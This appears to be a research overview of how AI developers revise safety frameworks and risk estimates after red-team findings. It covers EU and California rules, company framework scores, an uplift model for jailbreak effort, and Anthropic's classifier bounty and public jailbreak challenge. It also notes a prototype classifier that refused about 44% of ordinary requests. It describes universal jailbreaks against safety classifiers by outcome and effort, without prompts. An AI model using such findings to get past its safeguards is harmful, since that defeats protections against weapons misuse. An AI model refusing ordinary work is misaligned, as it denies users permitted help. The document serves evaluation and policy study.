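METR's *Safety Security Framework* (2025), a template that companies can adapt, links to the Code and has sections on what should trigger a reassessment of the framework and what the reassessment should contain. Version 3.0 of Google's framework, published two months after the Code, uses almost the same phrase about a justification being undermined, but applies it to new versions of a model. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* reports that Google added its legal obligations to its existing framework, whereas Anthropic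 and OpenAI published separate frameworks for the European and Californian rules.

The duties took effect in August 2025, but the AI Act did not let the Commission enforce them with fines until August 2026. Before that date, the rule on updates depended mainly on companies' willingness to follow it.

### American state laws

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer decides when to update it, including any criteria that trigger an update. It must also explain how the developer decides that a model has changed enough to need a new public report. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

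The law leaves the choice of criteria to the developer. It sets strict rules for changes to the framework, but a new jailbreak does not by itself require the developer to correct an earlier report on a model. A developer must publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified model, so the original report on an unmodified model can remain unchanged.

SB 53 also covers models that a company uses internally, perhaps long before it releases them. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. Officials could use these summaries to see how an assessment changes between releases, but the developer does not have to publish them.

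The penalty is up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. What counts as a violation remains legally unclear, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also requires large developers to publish safety rules and report serious incidents. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

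SB 53 gives companies a reason to word their promises loosely, because it makes those promises legally enforceable. A company that writes that it "will" update its safety case after red-teaming could break the law by failing to do so, whereas writing that it "may" update the case if it considers this necessary promises almost nothing that a court could test. Google changed its wording a week before California's governor signed the law, but nothing in the framework connects the two events.

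Even a firm commitment may mean little if there is no penalty for breaking it. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the usual summary of test results, although it had committed to share such results. A draft of xAI's framework had also set specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks, and the final framework, published that August, omitted the thresholds.

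The main rules on updates compare as follows.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Decision-maker | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, February 2025 | Red-teaming and revised threat models | None | A governance body before release; nobody named for updates | None required |
| Google, September 2025 | Monitoring, if Google considers an update necessary; a materially more capable version | None for monitoring | An unnamed "governance function" reviews material updates | None required |
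| Google, April 2026 | Monitoring, including incidents; a more capable version that could undermine the old justification | None for monitoring | An unnamed "governance function" reviews material updates | None required |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A change that makes the old reports inapplicable; an unexpected gain in capability | Before release | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Findings with each frontier release |
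| EU Code of Practice | Justification materially undermined | Reasonable time; before release for planned changes; every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | The developer, supervised by the AI Office | A summary, where needed to assess or reduce the risk |
| SB 53, frameworks | The developer's own criteria; yearly review | 30 days to publish a material change | The developer | The framework and reasons for changes |
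| SB 53, models | A new or substantially modified model | By the time of release | The developer | A public report |
| SB 53, internal use | An assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months or another reasonable schedule | The developer | None; the summary goes to the state |

### How twelve companies scored

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored the frameworks of all twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether a company uses its red teams' findings to improve its risk models, the study's term for accounts of how a model could lead to harm. No company scored above 10% on this criterion, where 0% means that a company does not mention the practice and 10% means that it barely acknowledges it.

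Updating a risk assessment is different from fixing the failures a red team finds. In the bioweapon example, suppose the red team notices that the model is only moderately good at planning experiments but excellent at explaining why one has failed. The developer could train the model to refuse the specific questions the red team asked. To use the finding properly, it would also have to add a step to its threat model in which a novice recovers from repeated failures, and then test how much the AI model helps with that step. Otherwise, its next assessment will leave out that step again.

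Even Google's February clause would not have fully met this standard. In it, Google promised to update the safety case through red-teaming and revisions to threat models, but did not connect the two. If a red team had shown that the threat model was incomplete, the clause would not have required anyone to change it.

The broader scores show how the companies compare.

| Company | Overall | Risk identification | Risk governance |
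|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 35% |
| G42 | 24% | 17% | 38% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 7% | 25% |
| Amazon | 18% | 11% | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 14% | 23% |
| Magic | 11% | 12% | 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% | 18% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 7% |

The criterion on red-team findings is part of risk identification, where OpenAI scored highest. The twelve companies also did badly at looking for kinds of danger they had not already listed, and none scored above 10%. Amazon and G42 indicate that red-teaming might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA mentions testing for "emerging risks", but no company describes a process for finding them.

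Meta did best at describing how harm could happen, scoring 41% on risk modelling, followed by xAI with 31%. Meta publishes specific threat scenarios and maps the steps that could lead to a catastrophe. This makes its threat model easier to correct, because a red team or an outside expert can point to the step that is wrong. Meta still scored no higher than 10% on using red-team findings, and it had not committed to letting red-teamers improve the scenarios it published.

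The scores measure what companies promise in their frameworks, which may differ from what they do. Stelling and colleagues excluded model cards and research papers, so a company that routinely revises its threat models after red-teaming would get no credit for this unless its framework mentioned it. They also didn't assess the quality of the commitments they found. The standard is deliberately ambitious, and the scoring involves judgement. SaferAI had also helped G42 write its framework. Other rankings differ. One that considers a wider range of evidence gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

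The finding about red teams is more robust than the rankings because it doesn't depend on small differences between scores. It means outsiders could not rely on any of the twelve frameworks to ensure that a company would correct its threat model after a red team found flaws in it. The finding applies to the frameworks as they stood when Stelling and colleagues assessed them. They assessed Anthropic's policy of May 2025, for example, which the company replaced in February 2026.

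Most companies could have scored much higher by adopting each other's practices. A framework that combined the best practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median of 18%. The gap was widest in governance, where such a framework would score 75% and the median was 20%. Anthropic scored 75% for having a senior executive responsible for risk, but the median score was zero. Seven companies also scored zero on internal audit. These roles matter for updates because someone has to be responsible for reopening an assessment when colleagues would rather not.

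Stelling and colleagues were also concerned that several companies measure risk by comparing their models with competitors', which could allow standards across the industry to fall together. Google, for example, considers whether other public models are similarly capable and have weaker protections, in which case its own release would add less risk. This is a reasonable way to measure uplift, but it means Google could judge its model safer because a rival had been careless, even if its own red team had learned nothing new.

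Some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification, and the study cites the phrase "may be updated if deemed necessary" as an example of Google's reliance on discretionary language. Version 3.0 of Google's framework lists the dates of earlier versions but not what changed, so readers had to compare the documents themselves to discover that "will" had become "may". Version 3.1 has a change log. Google had promised to update the framework at least once a year and now promises only to review it, another small revision that is not among the six changes Rijo describes from the log.

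## 2025: turning red-team results into an estimate of risk

The European Code of Practice requires a developer to update its report when something has "materially undermined" its reasoning, but it doesn't explain how to tell whether a red team's result is material. If a red team gets past a model's safeguards in 20 hours, the risk depends on how many attackers would keep trying for 20 hours, how many of those would succeed, and how much damage they would do.

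In a May 2025 paper, Clymer and colleagues proposed a way to estimate risk from red-team results. Their hypothetical developer measures how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards, estimates how many would-be attackers would put in that effort, and compares the resulting risk with a limit. The developer repeats the calculation for as long as the model is in use. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the AI Security Institute's summary of the paper, presents the method as a way to base release and access decisions on measurements of the safeguards.

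Clymer and colleagues make what *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, calls a control safety case. Their argument relies on measures that stop people from misusing a model's dangerous capabilities, whereas an argument from inability relies on the model lacking those capabilities.

### Measuring the effort

The developer's threat specialists start by writing a set of harmful requests that covers each stage of the path to harm, in roughly the proportions a real attacker would need. They withhold the set from the engineers who build the safeguards, who might otherwise tune the safeguards to those requests.

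Red-teamers then try to get answers to the requests, in any wording and any order. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's answer). For each red-teamer, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the hours spent evading safeguards. Someone who takes 40 hours to get 5 answers and then gets 30 more in an hour has probably found a universal jailbreak.

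Some safeguards, such as account bans, are awkward to test this way. Red-teamers who kept getting banned would spend less time looking for jailbreaks. In the main test, instead of banning them, the developer tells them when it would have done so and adds hours to their score. A separate red team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, and experts adjust the result for illegal methods that the team cannot try.

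Patching causes a different problem, because a red-teamer with a universal jailbreak could finish the whole set of requests before the next daily update to the defences. A real novice could use only a few answers a day and would spend the rest of the day on other work. To match this slower pace in the test, the developer patches after every three answers or every 24 hours, whichever comes sooner.

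Finally, the developer combines the curves into a distribution of the time needed to get any given number of answers. This requires extrapolating beyond what the red team did, and the difficulty of doing so is one reason Clymer and colleagues recommend testing continuously.

### From hours to harm

The next step is what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model, which represents safeguards as a delay. Attackers still need the same answers, but getting them takes longer, and more of them give up.

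Suppose a novice can make use of three answers a day, so that 90 answers from an unprotected model would take 30 days. If evading the safeguards for those 90 answers takes another 25 days, the novice reaches on day 55 the chance of success they would otherwise have had on day 30. In symbols:

S(r/Q + E) = U(r/Q)

Here r is the number of requests, Q is the number a novice makes per day, and E is the time spent evading safeguards to get all r answers. U(t) is the chance of success after time t with the unprotected model, and S(t) is the chance with the safeguards in place.

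Attackers differ in how long they will keep trying. The developer takes each possible length of time, multiplies the share of attackers who would spend that long by their chance of success, and adds up the results. If f(t) describes how the attackers' time is distributed, the overall chance that an attempt succeeds is:

P = ∫ S(t) f(t) dt

Expected harm per year is the number of attempts, times this chance, times the damage from a success. Clymer and colleagues model only novices. Extending their formula to several types of attacker, such as novices, trained scientists and criminal groups, gives a sum with one term for each type, i:

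H = Σᵢ Aᵢ × Pᵢ × Dᵢ

The table shows where the values come from.

| Term | Meaning | Source of the value |
|---|---|---|
| H | Expected harm per year, in deaths or money | The calculation |
| A | Attempts per year by one type of attacker | Threat specialists' estimates |
| P | Chance that an attempt succeeds with the model's help | Calculated from U, Q, E and f |
| U | Chance of success after a given time with the unprotected model | Specialists' estimates, using tests of dangerous capabilities |
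| Q | Requests an attacker makes per day | Specialists' estimates, using the same tests |
| E | Time spent evading safeguards | The red team |
| f | How long attackers keep trying before they give up | Specialists' estimates |
| D | Average damage from one success | Threat specialists' estimates |

The developer estimates how much risk the model adds by subtracting the harm it would expect if the model were not available. The paper's formula for that baseline uses the success curve for the unprotected model. This looks like a misprint, because by the paper's definitions it should use the curve for people without the AI assistant.

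In the model, an effort counts as an attempt only if a novice spends more than two weeks on it. The number of attempts per year is fixed, each attempt is independent of the others, and the AI assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. Clymer and colleagues admit that some of their assumptions are false but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative, so that any error overstates the risk.

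### A worked revision

All the numbers in this example are invented. A developer expects 20 attempts a year by novices. Evading its safeguards takes 200 hours, and 5% of attackers would persist that long. Those who persist have a 1% chance of success, those who give up have none, and a success would cause $1 billion of damage. The chance of success without the model is close enough to zero to ignore. The expected harm is:

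20 × 5% × 1% × $1 billion = $10 million a year

The developer has set a limit of $15 million a year, which corresponds to 7.5% of attackers persisting. It releases the model.

Then an outside researcher finds a trick that cuts the effort to 20 hours, and 40% of attackers would persist for that long. While the flaw is open, harm accumulates at a rate of $80 million a year. The effect on the whole year depends on how long the flaw stays open. If the developer fixes it in 5 days, the average share of attackers who persist is:

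(5 × 40% + 360 × 5%) ÷ 365 = 5.5%

If it stays open for 90 days, the average is:

(90 × 40% + 275 × 5%) ÷ 365 = 13.6%

| Days the flaw is open | Average share who persist | Expected harm for the year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | $10 million |
| 5 | 5.5% | $11 million |
| 26 | 7.5% | $15 million |
| 90 | 13.6% | $27 million |
| 365 | 40% | $80 million |

If the repair takes 5 days, the estimate barely changes and a patch may be enough. The developer has about 26 days to finish the repair before the harm exceeds the limit. If it takes 90 days, the harm is nearly twice the limit, so the published assessment is wrong and the developer should revise it.

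A flaw's exposure time starts when attackers can first use it, which may be long before the developer hears of it. If a trick circulates on a private forum for 85 days before the developer finds out, and the developer fixes it 5 days later, the flaw was open for 90 days. A company that reports only how fast it patches known flaws would report 5 days and leave out the other 85.

The 26 days also have to cover every flaw of this kind in the year, so five flaws that each stay open for 5 days use up 25 of them. If the developer finds one a month and fixes each in 5 days, the flaws are open for 60 days in total. The average share then rises to 10.8%, and the expected harm for the year rises to about $22 million, which is over the limit.

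The calculation also assumes that finding a way through takes 200 hours again after each patch, but the discovery casts doubt on the red team's original result. The developer should send the red team back. If the team now finds another way through in 100 hours, and 12% of attackers would persist that long, the expected harm is $24 million a year even with every known flaw fixed. The developer would then need to revise its assessment, because the original 200 hours was an overestimate.

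Averaging over a year can also mislead. The limit may be meant to apply at every moment, in which case a rate of $80 million a year is unacceptable even for 5 days. Averaging also assumes that attackers change their behaviour on the day the flaw appears and change back on the day it is fixed. In practice, someone who needs weeks of help could not finish in 5 days, but would keep any answers they had collected.

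### How long a developer can wait

Clymer and colleagues deal with unfinished attempts by simulating them. The developer in their example releases a model only if the estimated risk is below the limit. It keeps the red team working after release, with months to search for jailbreaks and a budget to buy them on black markets, as a novice might. If the estimate is on course to exceed the limit, the developer corrects the problem within a month.

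To check whether a month is soon enough, the developer simulates many attempts that begin at random times, then assumes that a universal jailbreak completely defeats the safeguards. An attacker who is partway through keeps their progress and continues at the faster pace of someone with an unprotected model. In the paper's example, the risk takes three months to cross the limit, so a developer that acts within one month has time to spare, even if it can't repair the safeguards and has to restrict access.

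The three months come from illustrative inputs and the month is arbitrary, as Clymer and colleagues say, but the comparison between them is important. A developer that promises to respond within a given time should be able to show that serious harm would take longer. If a new model lets novices work twice as fast, the old promise may no longer be enough. The policies also depend on staff being able to act in time, so Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers run drills before release.

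The simulation assumes that a jailbreak doesn't change the number or timing of attempts. This is doubtful if the jailbreak is famous. In the invented example, if publicity doubled the rate of attempts while the flaw was open, the expected harm with a 90-day repair would be about $47 million instead of $27 million.

The method also fails for harms that need only a few answers. Clymer and colleagues focus mostly on attackers who need help over days or weeks. If one good answer is enough, the harm may happen before any patch, and they leave that problem to future work.

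The safety case combines these pieces into an argument that the model does not raise the risk above the limit. The argument depends on four claims: that novices using one particular path to harm are the only serious danger, that the red team's results and the uplift model do not understate the risk over the coming month, that the developer will respond within that month, and that the safeguards will stay in place. A new finding can therefore change the risk estimate, or it can disprove a claim that recalculating the estimate would not fix, such as the claim that only novices matter.

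### How far to trust the inputs

The red team's hours are measured, but many of the other inputs are specialists' estimates. There is no record, for example, of how many novices would try to make a biological weapon with a chatbot, or of when they would give up. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that the absence of biological attacks in recent years at least puts an upper bound on the risk. But that bound applies to the past, when would-be attackers had weaker models or none.

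Small errors in the estimates can change the decision. If 10% of attackers, rather than 5%, would persist for 200 hours, the expected harm in the example is $20 million, and the developer should not have released the model.

Comparisons between rows of the table are more reliable than the dollar figures, because the number of attempts, the chance of success for those who persist and the damage affect every row equally. If the developer has overestimated all three, a 90-day repair is still about two and a half times as harmful as a 5-day repair. The developer can therefore use the method to decide how much to spend on faster repairs even when it has little confidence in the dollar figures, but it cannot use those figures to show that it is below the limit.

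Experts disagree widely about such quantities. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built risk models for nine kinds of cyberattack. They asked 43 cybersecurity experts to help with one of these models, which covered a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized business, and nine agreed. The experts gave their estimates separately, discussed them in a workshop, and then estimated again.

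The experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers and the amount of damage than about the chance that a step in the attack would succeed. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the other quantities have no upper limit. One expert, asked how much AI would increase a quantity, gave a figure that was a third of the estimate for attackers without AI, apparently because the expert had ignored that estimate. Some experts whose answers were far from the group's average gave suitably wide ranges, but others were as confident as their colleagues.

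The researchers also asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five imaginary experts. Its probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities were much more conservative. The two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk could differ more than tenfold, and neither group has been shown to be right. Using a language model to estimate the danger of language models is also somewhat circular.

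In a small test for the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities, and the reasons given for those three, before sending them all to an expert for review. The expert objected to all three. This suggests that a reviewer can catch bad estimates, at least in cybersecurity, where there is some history to compare them with.

Red-teamers may also represent real attackers poorly. Clymer and colleagues mostly address this by making the test easier to beat than the real product. Their red-teamers are more skilled than novices and can choose the easiest requests, whereas a real attacker needs particular answers in a particular order. The developer also drops contractors who perform much worse than the rest.

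A harder problem with averages is that attackers can share a successful method. Suppose one red-teamer out of ten gets through in 20 hours and the other nine take 220. The average is 200 hours, but if the fastest one were an outsider who posted the method online, everyone would need 20 hours or less. Clymer and colleagues keep the whole distribution, so the fast result isn't lost, but they still treat attempts as independent. To account for sharing, they let the red team search the internet and black markets after release, so that it finds a shared jailbreak about as quickly as an attacker would. Bug bounties can supply some of the same evidence. Neither approach helps with a method that attackers keep secret.

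Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters", but think that it is generally better than having no model. They suggest dealing with the uncertainty through conservative choices, but warn that a developer that is too conservative could keep "crying wolf" and impose unnecessary restrictions. They leave open how to make an evaluation reliable without making it very conservative.

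### Later risk models

The cyberattack models, which Murray and others at SaferAI built with experts from other organisations, improve on the paper's treatment of attackers. Clymer and colleagues fix the number of attempts in advance, whereas Murray and colleagues estimate four quantities separately for each kind of attack: the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance of success, and the damage. AI can change all four, and a change in one need not involve a change in another. A tool that writes convincing phishing emails may attract new criminals and let existing ones send more emails, even if each email is no more likely to work.

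They use separate risk models for different attackers, from amateurs to the most capable states. Each risk model breaks an attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods, and starts with an estimate of the harm without AI. The experts then estimate how each quantity in the risk model would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve a given test problem. A computer draws thousands of values from the experts' ranges and calculates the harm for each draw, producing a range of results rather than a single figure.

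In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI available in late 2025 increased the estimated harm. The decreases in the other two may not reflect a real drop in harm. The simulated experts thought AI tools might slow skilled attackers down, but they also gave narrower ranges than the no-AI estimates had, which removed some extreme values and lowered the average. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

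These models also leave out the effect of safeguards, which Clymer and colleagues measured. They assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI, so a new jailbreak would not change the results. They rely on standard capability tests because, as Murray and colleagues explain in the methodology paper, red-teaming evidence applies to one AI model and quickly becomes obsolete. A developer could combine the approaches by taking the attackers and damage from SaferAI's models and the effect of safeguards from its own red team. The sum over attacker types given earlier is a simple version of this.

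In cybersecurity, at least, researchers can study real attacks. Murray and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Rodriguez and colleagues that drew on more than 12,000 real incidents of AI use in cyberattacks to estimate how much AI cut the cost of the most expensive steps. But the records are incomplete, because criminals rarely publicise their failures and victims may hide attacks to protect their reputations. Criminals also change their methods so often that data more than a year old may be misleading.

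Estimates of AI's effects can become outdated even faster. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* models self-spreading programs that destroy data, like WannaCry and NotPetya. It divides the risk into attackers' capability, their willingness to attack, and the damage. The main obstacle it identifies is finding a rare kind of software flaw that lets a worm spread without anyone clicking on anything. GovAI surveyed cybersecurity experts and skilled forecasters in 2025, before Anthropic developed Claude Mythos. A model that is much better at finding such flaws would be a reason to survey them again, even if nothing else had changed.

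*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026) reported on a workshop where 22 experts discussed these difficulties. Most risk models describe one attack against one set of defences at one moment. They also cover only some of the ways harm could happen, so their totals may be lower bounds. A lower bound is acceptable for choosing between two safeguards, but a developer needs an upper bound to show that its risk is below a limit.

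Nobody can check risk models against the catastrophes they are meant to help prevent, because those have not happened. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing parts of a model instead. For example, a trial that measures how much an AI system helps novices can test the model's estimated chance of success. Developers can also build several risk models on different assumptions. If the estimates of damage differ but the same safeguard helps most in every model, developers can still prioritize that safeguard.

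Jackson and colleagues also review Bayesian updating, an established way to refine an estimate as new results arrive, including those of red teams. In the invented example, suppose the developer starts out only 80% sure that evasion takes 200 hours, and thinks there is a 20% chance that an undiscovered 20-hour trick exists and that attackers will find it. The expected share of attackers who persist is then:

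80% × 5% + 20% × 40% = 12%

This exceeds the 7.5% limit even though no one has found a flaw yet. Suppose a month of red-teaming would have a 50% chance of finding the trick if it existed. If the red team finds nothing in the first month, the chance that the trick exists falls from 20% to 11%, and the expected share falls to 8.9%. If it finds nothing in the second month either, the expected share falls to 7.1%, which is below the limit, and the developer could justify a release.

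This calculation shows how much a failed red-teaming exercise should change the estimate, but only if the 50% is right and the team searches afresh in the second month. If the team repeats the methods that failed in the first month, the estimate should hardly change. A single success outweighs all the failures because it shows that the trick exists.

Workshop participants did not agree on how often developers should update their risk models. Most thought that significant new evidence should trigger an update, and that a fixed schedule alone was not enough. Jackson and colleagues propose recording the assumption behind each number, the evidence for it and the developer's confidence in it, so that staff can see which numbers a new finding affects. In the invented example, the record for "5% persist" would include the assumption that evasion takes 200 hours, so staff would see that the outside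 researcher's 20-hour trick affects that number. Someone would still need the time and authority to redo the calculation, and the participants worried that there were too few people and too little money for this work.

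## 2025 to 2026: how long red-team evidence stays valid

In February 2025, Anthropic reported on two large tests of a new safeguard. Outsiders spent more than 3,000 hours on the first test without finding a universal jailbreak, but one team in the second test found one within a week. The results are more compatible than they look, and comparing them shows how much a developer can conclude when a red team finds nothing.

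### A bounty and a public challenge

The safeguard was a pair of classifiers, one for users' questions and one for the model's answers. Anthropic trained them on examples that a language model had generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company tested a prototype through a private bug bounty. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants and counted 183 as active, meaning they had sent at least 15 queries and been blocked by the classifiers at least three times. Participants could earn up to $15,000 for a single method that got answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if an automated grader judged that it had at least half the detail of an answer from a model without safeguards.

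The participants submitted 113 reports, and none answered all ten questions. Nine answered more than six, but when the researchers required full detail instead of half, none answered more than five. The figure of 3,000 hours is a cautious reading of a usage-log estimate with a mean of 4,720 hours and a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Sharma and colleagues warn that even this may be too high, because they calibrated it with participants' self-reported hours.

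The public demonstration ran from 3 to 10 February 2025. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), nobody answered all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of the four had found a universal jailbreak and another a borderline case, and it paid the four a total of $55,000.

| | Private bounty | Public demonstration |
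|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 active | 339 who got past the first question |
| Duration | About two months | Seven days |
| Estimated effort | Over 3,000 hours | About 3,700 hours |
| Questions | Ten, on four kinds of weapon | Eight, on chemical weapons |
| Feedback | Usually one retry, after learning which answers had passed | An automated grader that participants could use repeatedly |
| Top prize | $15,000 | $20,000, announced on the third day |
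| Universal jailbreaks | None | One, and one borderline case |

The classifiers were different too. The prototype in the bounty refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service, far too much for a commercial product. Sharma and colleagues describe a later version covering chemical weapons, which raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points. The demonstration covered the same subject and probably used that version or a similar one. The bounty therefore fails one of Clymer and colleagues' conditions for red-teaming, which is that the tested safeguards be no stronger than those in the released product.

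The demonstration was harder on the classifiers than real use would be. A real attacker has no grader and would have to try an answer to find out whether it was correct. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas it could have patched a real product.

The results of both tests depended on how success was defined. Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, was disappointed that Anthropic had set a single universal jailbreak as the goal of the bounty, because a method that worked on only some of the questions would still show a worrying gap. Anthropic's definition fits the threat from a novice who needs help with nearly every step better than the threat from someone who needs only two or three answers. Sharma and colleagues also found that many of the best reports had exploited weaknesses in the grading, so a high score did not always mean that the classifiers had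 failed.

One bounty report looked like a universal jailbreak at first. The researchers didn't count it because they traced it to a fault in how they had installed the classifiers, which let users see some text after a classifier had flagged it. Excluding it was fair in a paper about classifiers, but an attacker would not care which part of the system had failed. Three months later, Anthropic wrote in a safeguards report that it would treat jailbreaks caused by infrastructure failures as legitimate vulnerabilities. By that standard, the bounty might have ended with one success instead of none.

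### What "nothing found" supports

Suppose red-teamers find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate, and each hour of work is independent of the others. If the rate is r per hour, the chance of finding none in n hours is:

e^(−rn)

If a red team finds flaws at an average rate of r per hour, its chance of finding none in n hours falls to 5% when rn is about 3. A team that finds nothing in n hours can therefore say with 95% confidence that r is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

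If the bounty involved 3,000 hours of red-teaming, the upper bound is one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours. At that rate, another 3,700 hours would produce an average of 3.7. The demonstration produced one, or two with the borderline case, which is well within the range consistent with the bounty's result. Using the mean estimate of 4,720 hours lowers the expected number to about 2.4, which doesn't change the conclusion. If the report that Anthropic set aside counts as a success, the upper bound rises to about 4.7 per 3,000 hours, and the next 3,700 hours would produce up to 5.9 on average.

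The demonstration also doesn't prove that its classifiers were weaker than the prototype. If the two systems had been equally strong, a single universal jailbreak in 6,700 hours of work would have had a 55% chance of being found in the last 3,700 hours.

A developer can use the rule to decide how much red-teaming it needs. To claim that attackers would find fewer than one universal jailbreak per 10,000 hours, it needs about 30,000 hours without a success, ten times the effort of the bounty. If the rule's assumptions hold, the bounty's 3,000 hours support only a claim of no more than one per 1,000 hours, which is much weaker than "no universal jailbreak in 3,000 hours" sounds.

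### Why attackers' hours are not independent

The assumptions fail first because an attacker builds on earlier work. Anthropic later estimated that the four people who answered every question in the demonstration each needed at least 33 hours. In the bounty, 3,000 hours divided among 183 people comes to about 16 hours each, or 26 using the mean estimate, so the typical participant may have stopped too early. If a hundred people each work for 30 hours and find nothing, they accumulate 3,000 hours without a successful attack, but their results don't show what any of them would have found in the fortieth hour.

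Counting people instead of hours is one way to allow for this. With no success among 183 people, the upper bound is 3/183, or about 1.6% per person. At that rate, up to 5.6 of the next 339 people might succeed. This bound is looser than the one based on hours, and it still assumes that the next group is no more skilled or persistent than the last.

Attackers also share their successes, and their failures overlap. If 50 people try the same well-known methods, the last 49 failures add almost nothing.

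How well a safeguard holds also depends on the question asked. In the bounty, over 30 reports answered the easiest question and only four answered the hardest. The safeguard is therefore weaker than the overall result suggests against an attacker who mostly needs answers to questions like the easiest one.

Finally, the rate at which attackers find universal jailbreaks changes over time. If attackers became twice as productive every six months, they would be four times as productive a year after the test. For a 3,000-hour test that found no universal jailbreaks, the upper bound would then have risen from one per 1,000 hours to four. The six-month doubling time is hypothetical, and no one has measured the real one. Without it, a developer can say what a red-teaming result meant on the day the test ended, but can't calculate how quickly it becomes outdated.

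### How the evidence entered a safeguards report

In May 2025, Anthropic used both tests to argue that it was ready to release models that might significantly help people with basic scientific training make such weapons. Its policy required stronger protections for these models, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) argues that the protections were sufficient. It assumes that an attacker needs answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months, and it treats a publicly known universal jailbreak as the most likely way to get them.

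The report relies more on the demonstration than on the bounty. Four of the 339 people who got past the first question answered all eight, and they took 50 hours on average. After the first seven answers, the eighth took at least three more hours. This supports the claim that jailbreaking the system takes skill and persistence.

The 50-hour average covers only the four people who succeeded, and the contest's seven-day limit excluded anyone who would have needed longer. All participants together spent about 925 hours for each person who answered every question. A developer worried about one skilled attacker should use the fastest time, 33 hours, while one estimating how often jailbreaks will appear among a large crowd should use the total effort.

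Anthropic also argued that jailbroken answers were worse than those of an unprotected model. Their average scores were lower on seven of the eight questions but slightly higher on the second, 4.8 against 4.4, although the report describes the unprotected model's scores as "consistently much higher". Participants had moved on as soon as an answer passed, so the scores don't show how good the jailbroken answers could have been.

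Anthropic stated three limits on this evidence. The classifiers it would release were smaller than those tested and had to refuse fewer harmless requests, so they might be easier to beat. A real attacker might ask easier questions. Red-teamers also had little experience with such systems and would probably get better at attacking them, though defenders would improve too.

To make up for the first limit, the company tested the classifiers it planned to release by replaying attacks from the earlier bounty that had produced answers with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's. The new classifiers blocked 98.3% of these attacks, compared with 93.1% for the older system. This shows that the new version was no worse at stopping old attacks, but it is weaker evidence about attacks designed against the new version.

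In a more relevant experiment, Anthropic tried to measure whether a defence would still work against later attacks. It divided about 16,000 prompts from the bounty into an earlier and a later half, then trained a classifier on variations of the earlier half. The success rate of the later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. Training took under an hour and evaluation another hour or two, though deployment could take days. However, red-teamers produced the later half while attacking the original classifiers, so unlike real attackers, they had no chance to adapt to the retrained one.

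The report concludes that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available "for 1 day out of 5–10, or less", which is at most 37 to 73 days a year. This estimate is a judgement and does not follow from any of the measured hours, but it is useful because people can check it. For example, it would be wrong if such jailbreaks were available for half of a three-month period. Anthropic wrote that it would probably notice if they were available far more often than it expected, and would then consider costly countermeasures.

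The company promised to investigate any meaningful weakening of the argument and correct it within 30 days, in addition to the yearly review that its policy already required. It would monitor, among other things, the number of active red-teamers and the black-market price of jailbreaks. Its bounty then paid up to $26,000, or $520 an hour for a jailbreak that took 50 hours to find. If criminals paid more, people might sell their discoveries instead of reporting them, and a lack of bounty reports would no longer be good evidence. The monitoring list sets no minimum time for finding a jailbreak, so a fall from 50 hours to 10 would not automatically count as a failure.

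### Later versions of the same safeguard

Later tests supported the caution about different classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports further bounty tests of four systems. The first had the same two-classifier design as the 2025 prototype but was smaller and refused far fewer harmless requests. After a self-reported average of 27 hours, red-teamers found four methods that got answers to all eight target questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gave.

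| System | Red-team queries | Methods that answered more than five questions | Methods that answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1, after 100 hours |
| Two such classifiers, a cheap one and a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | None in the bounty |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | None |

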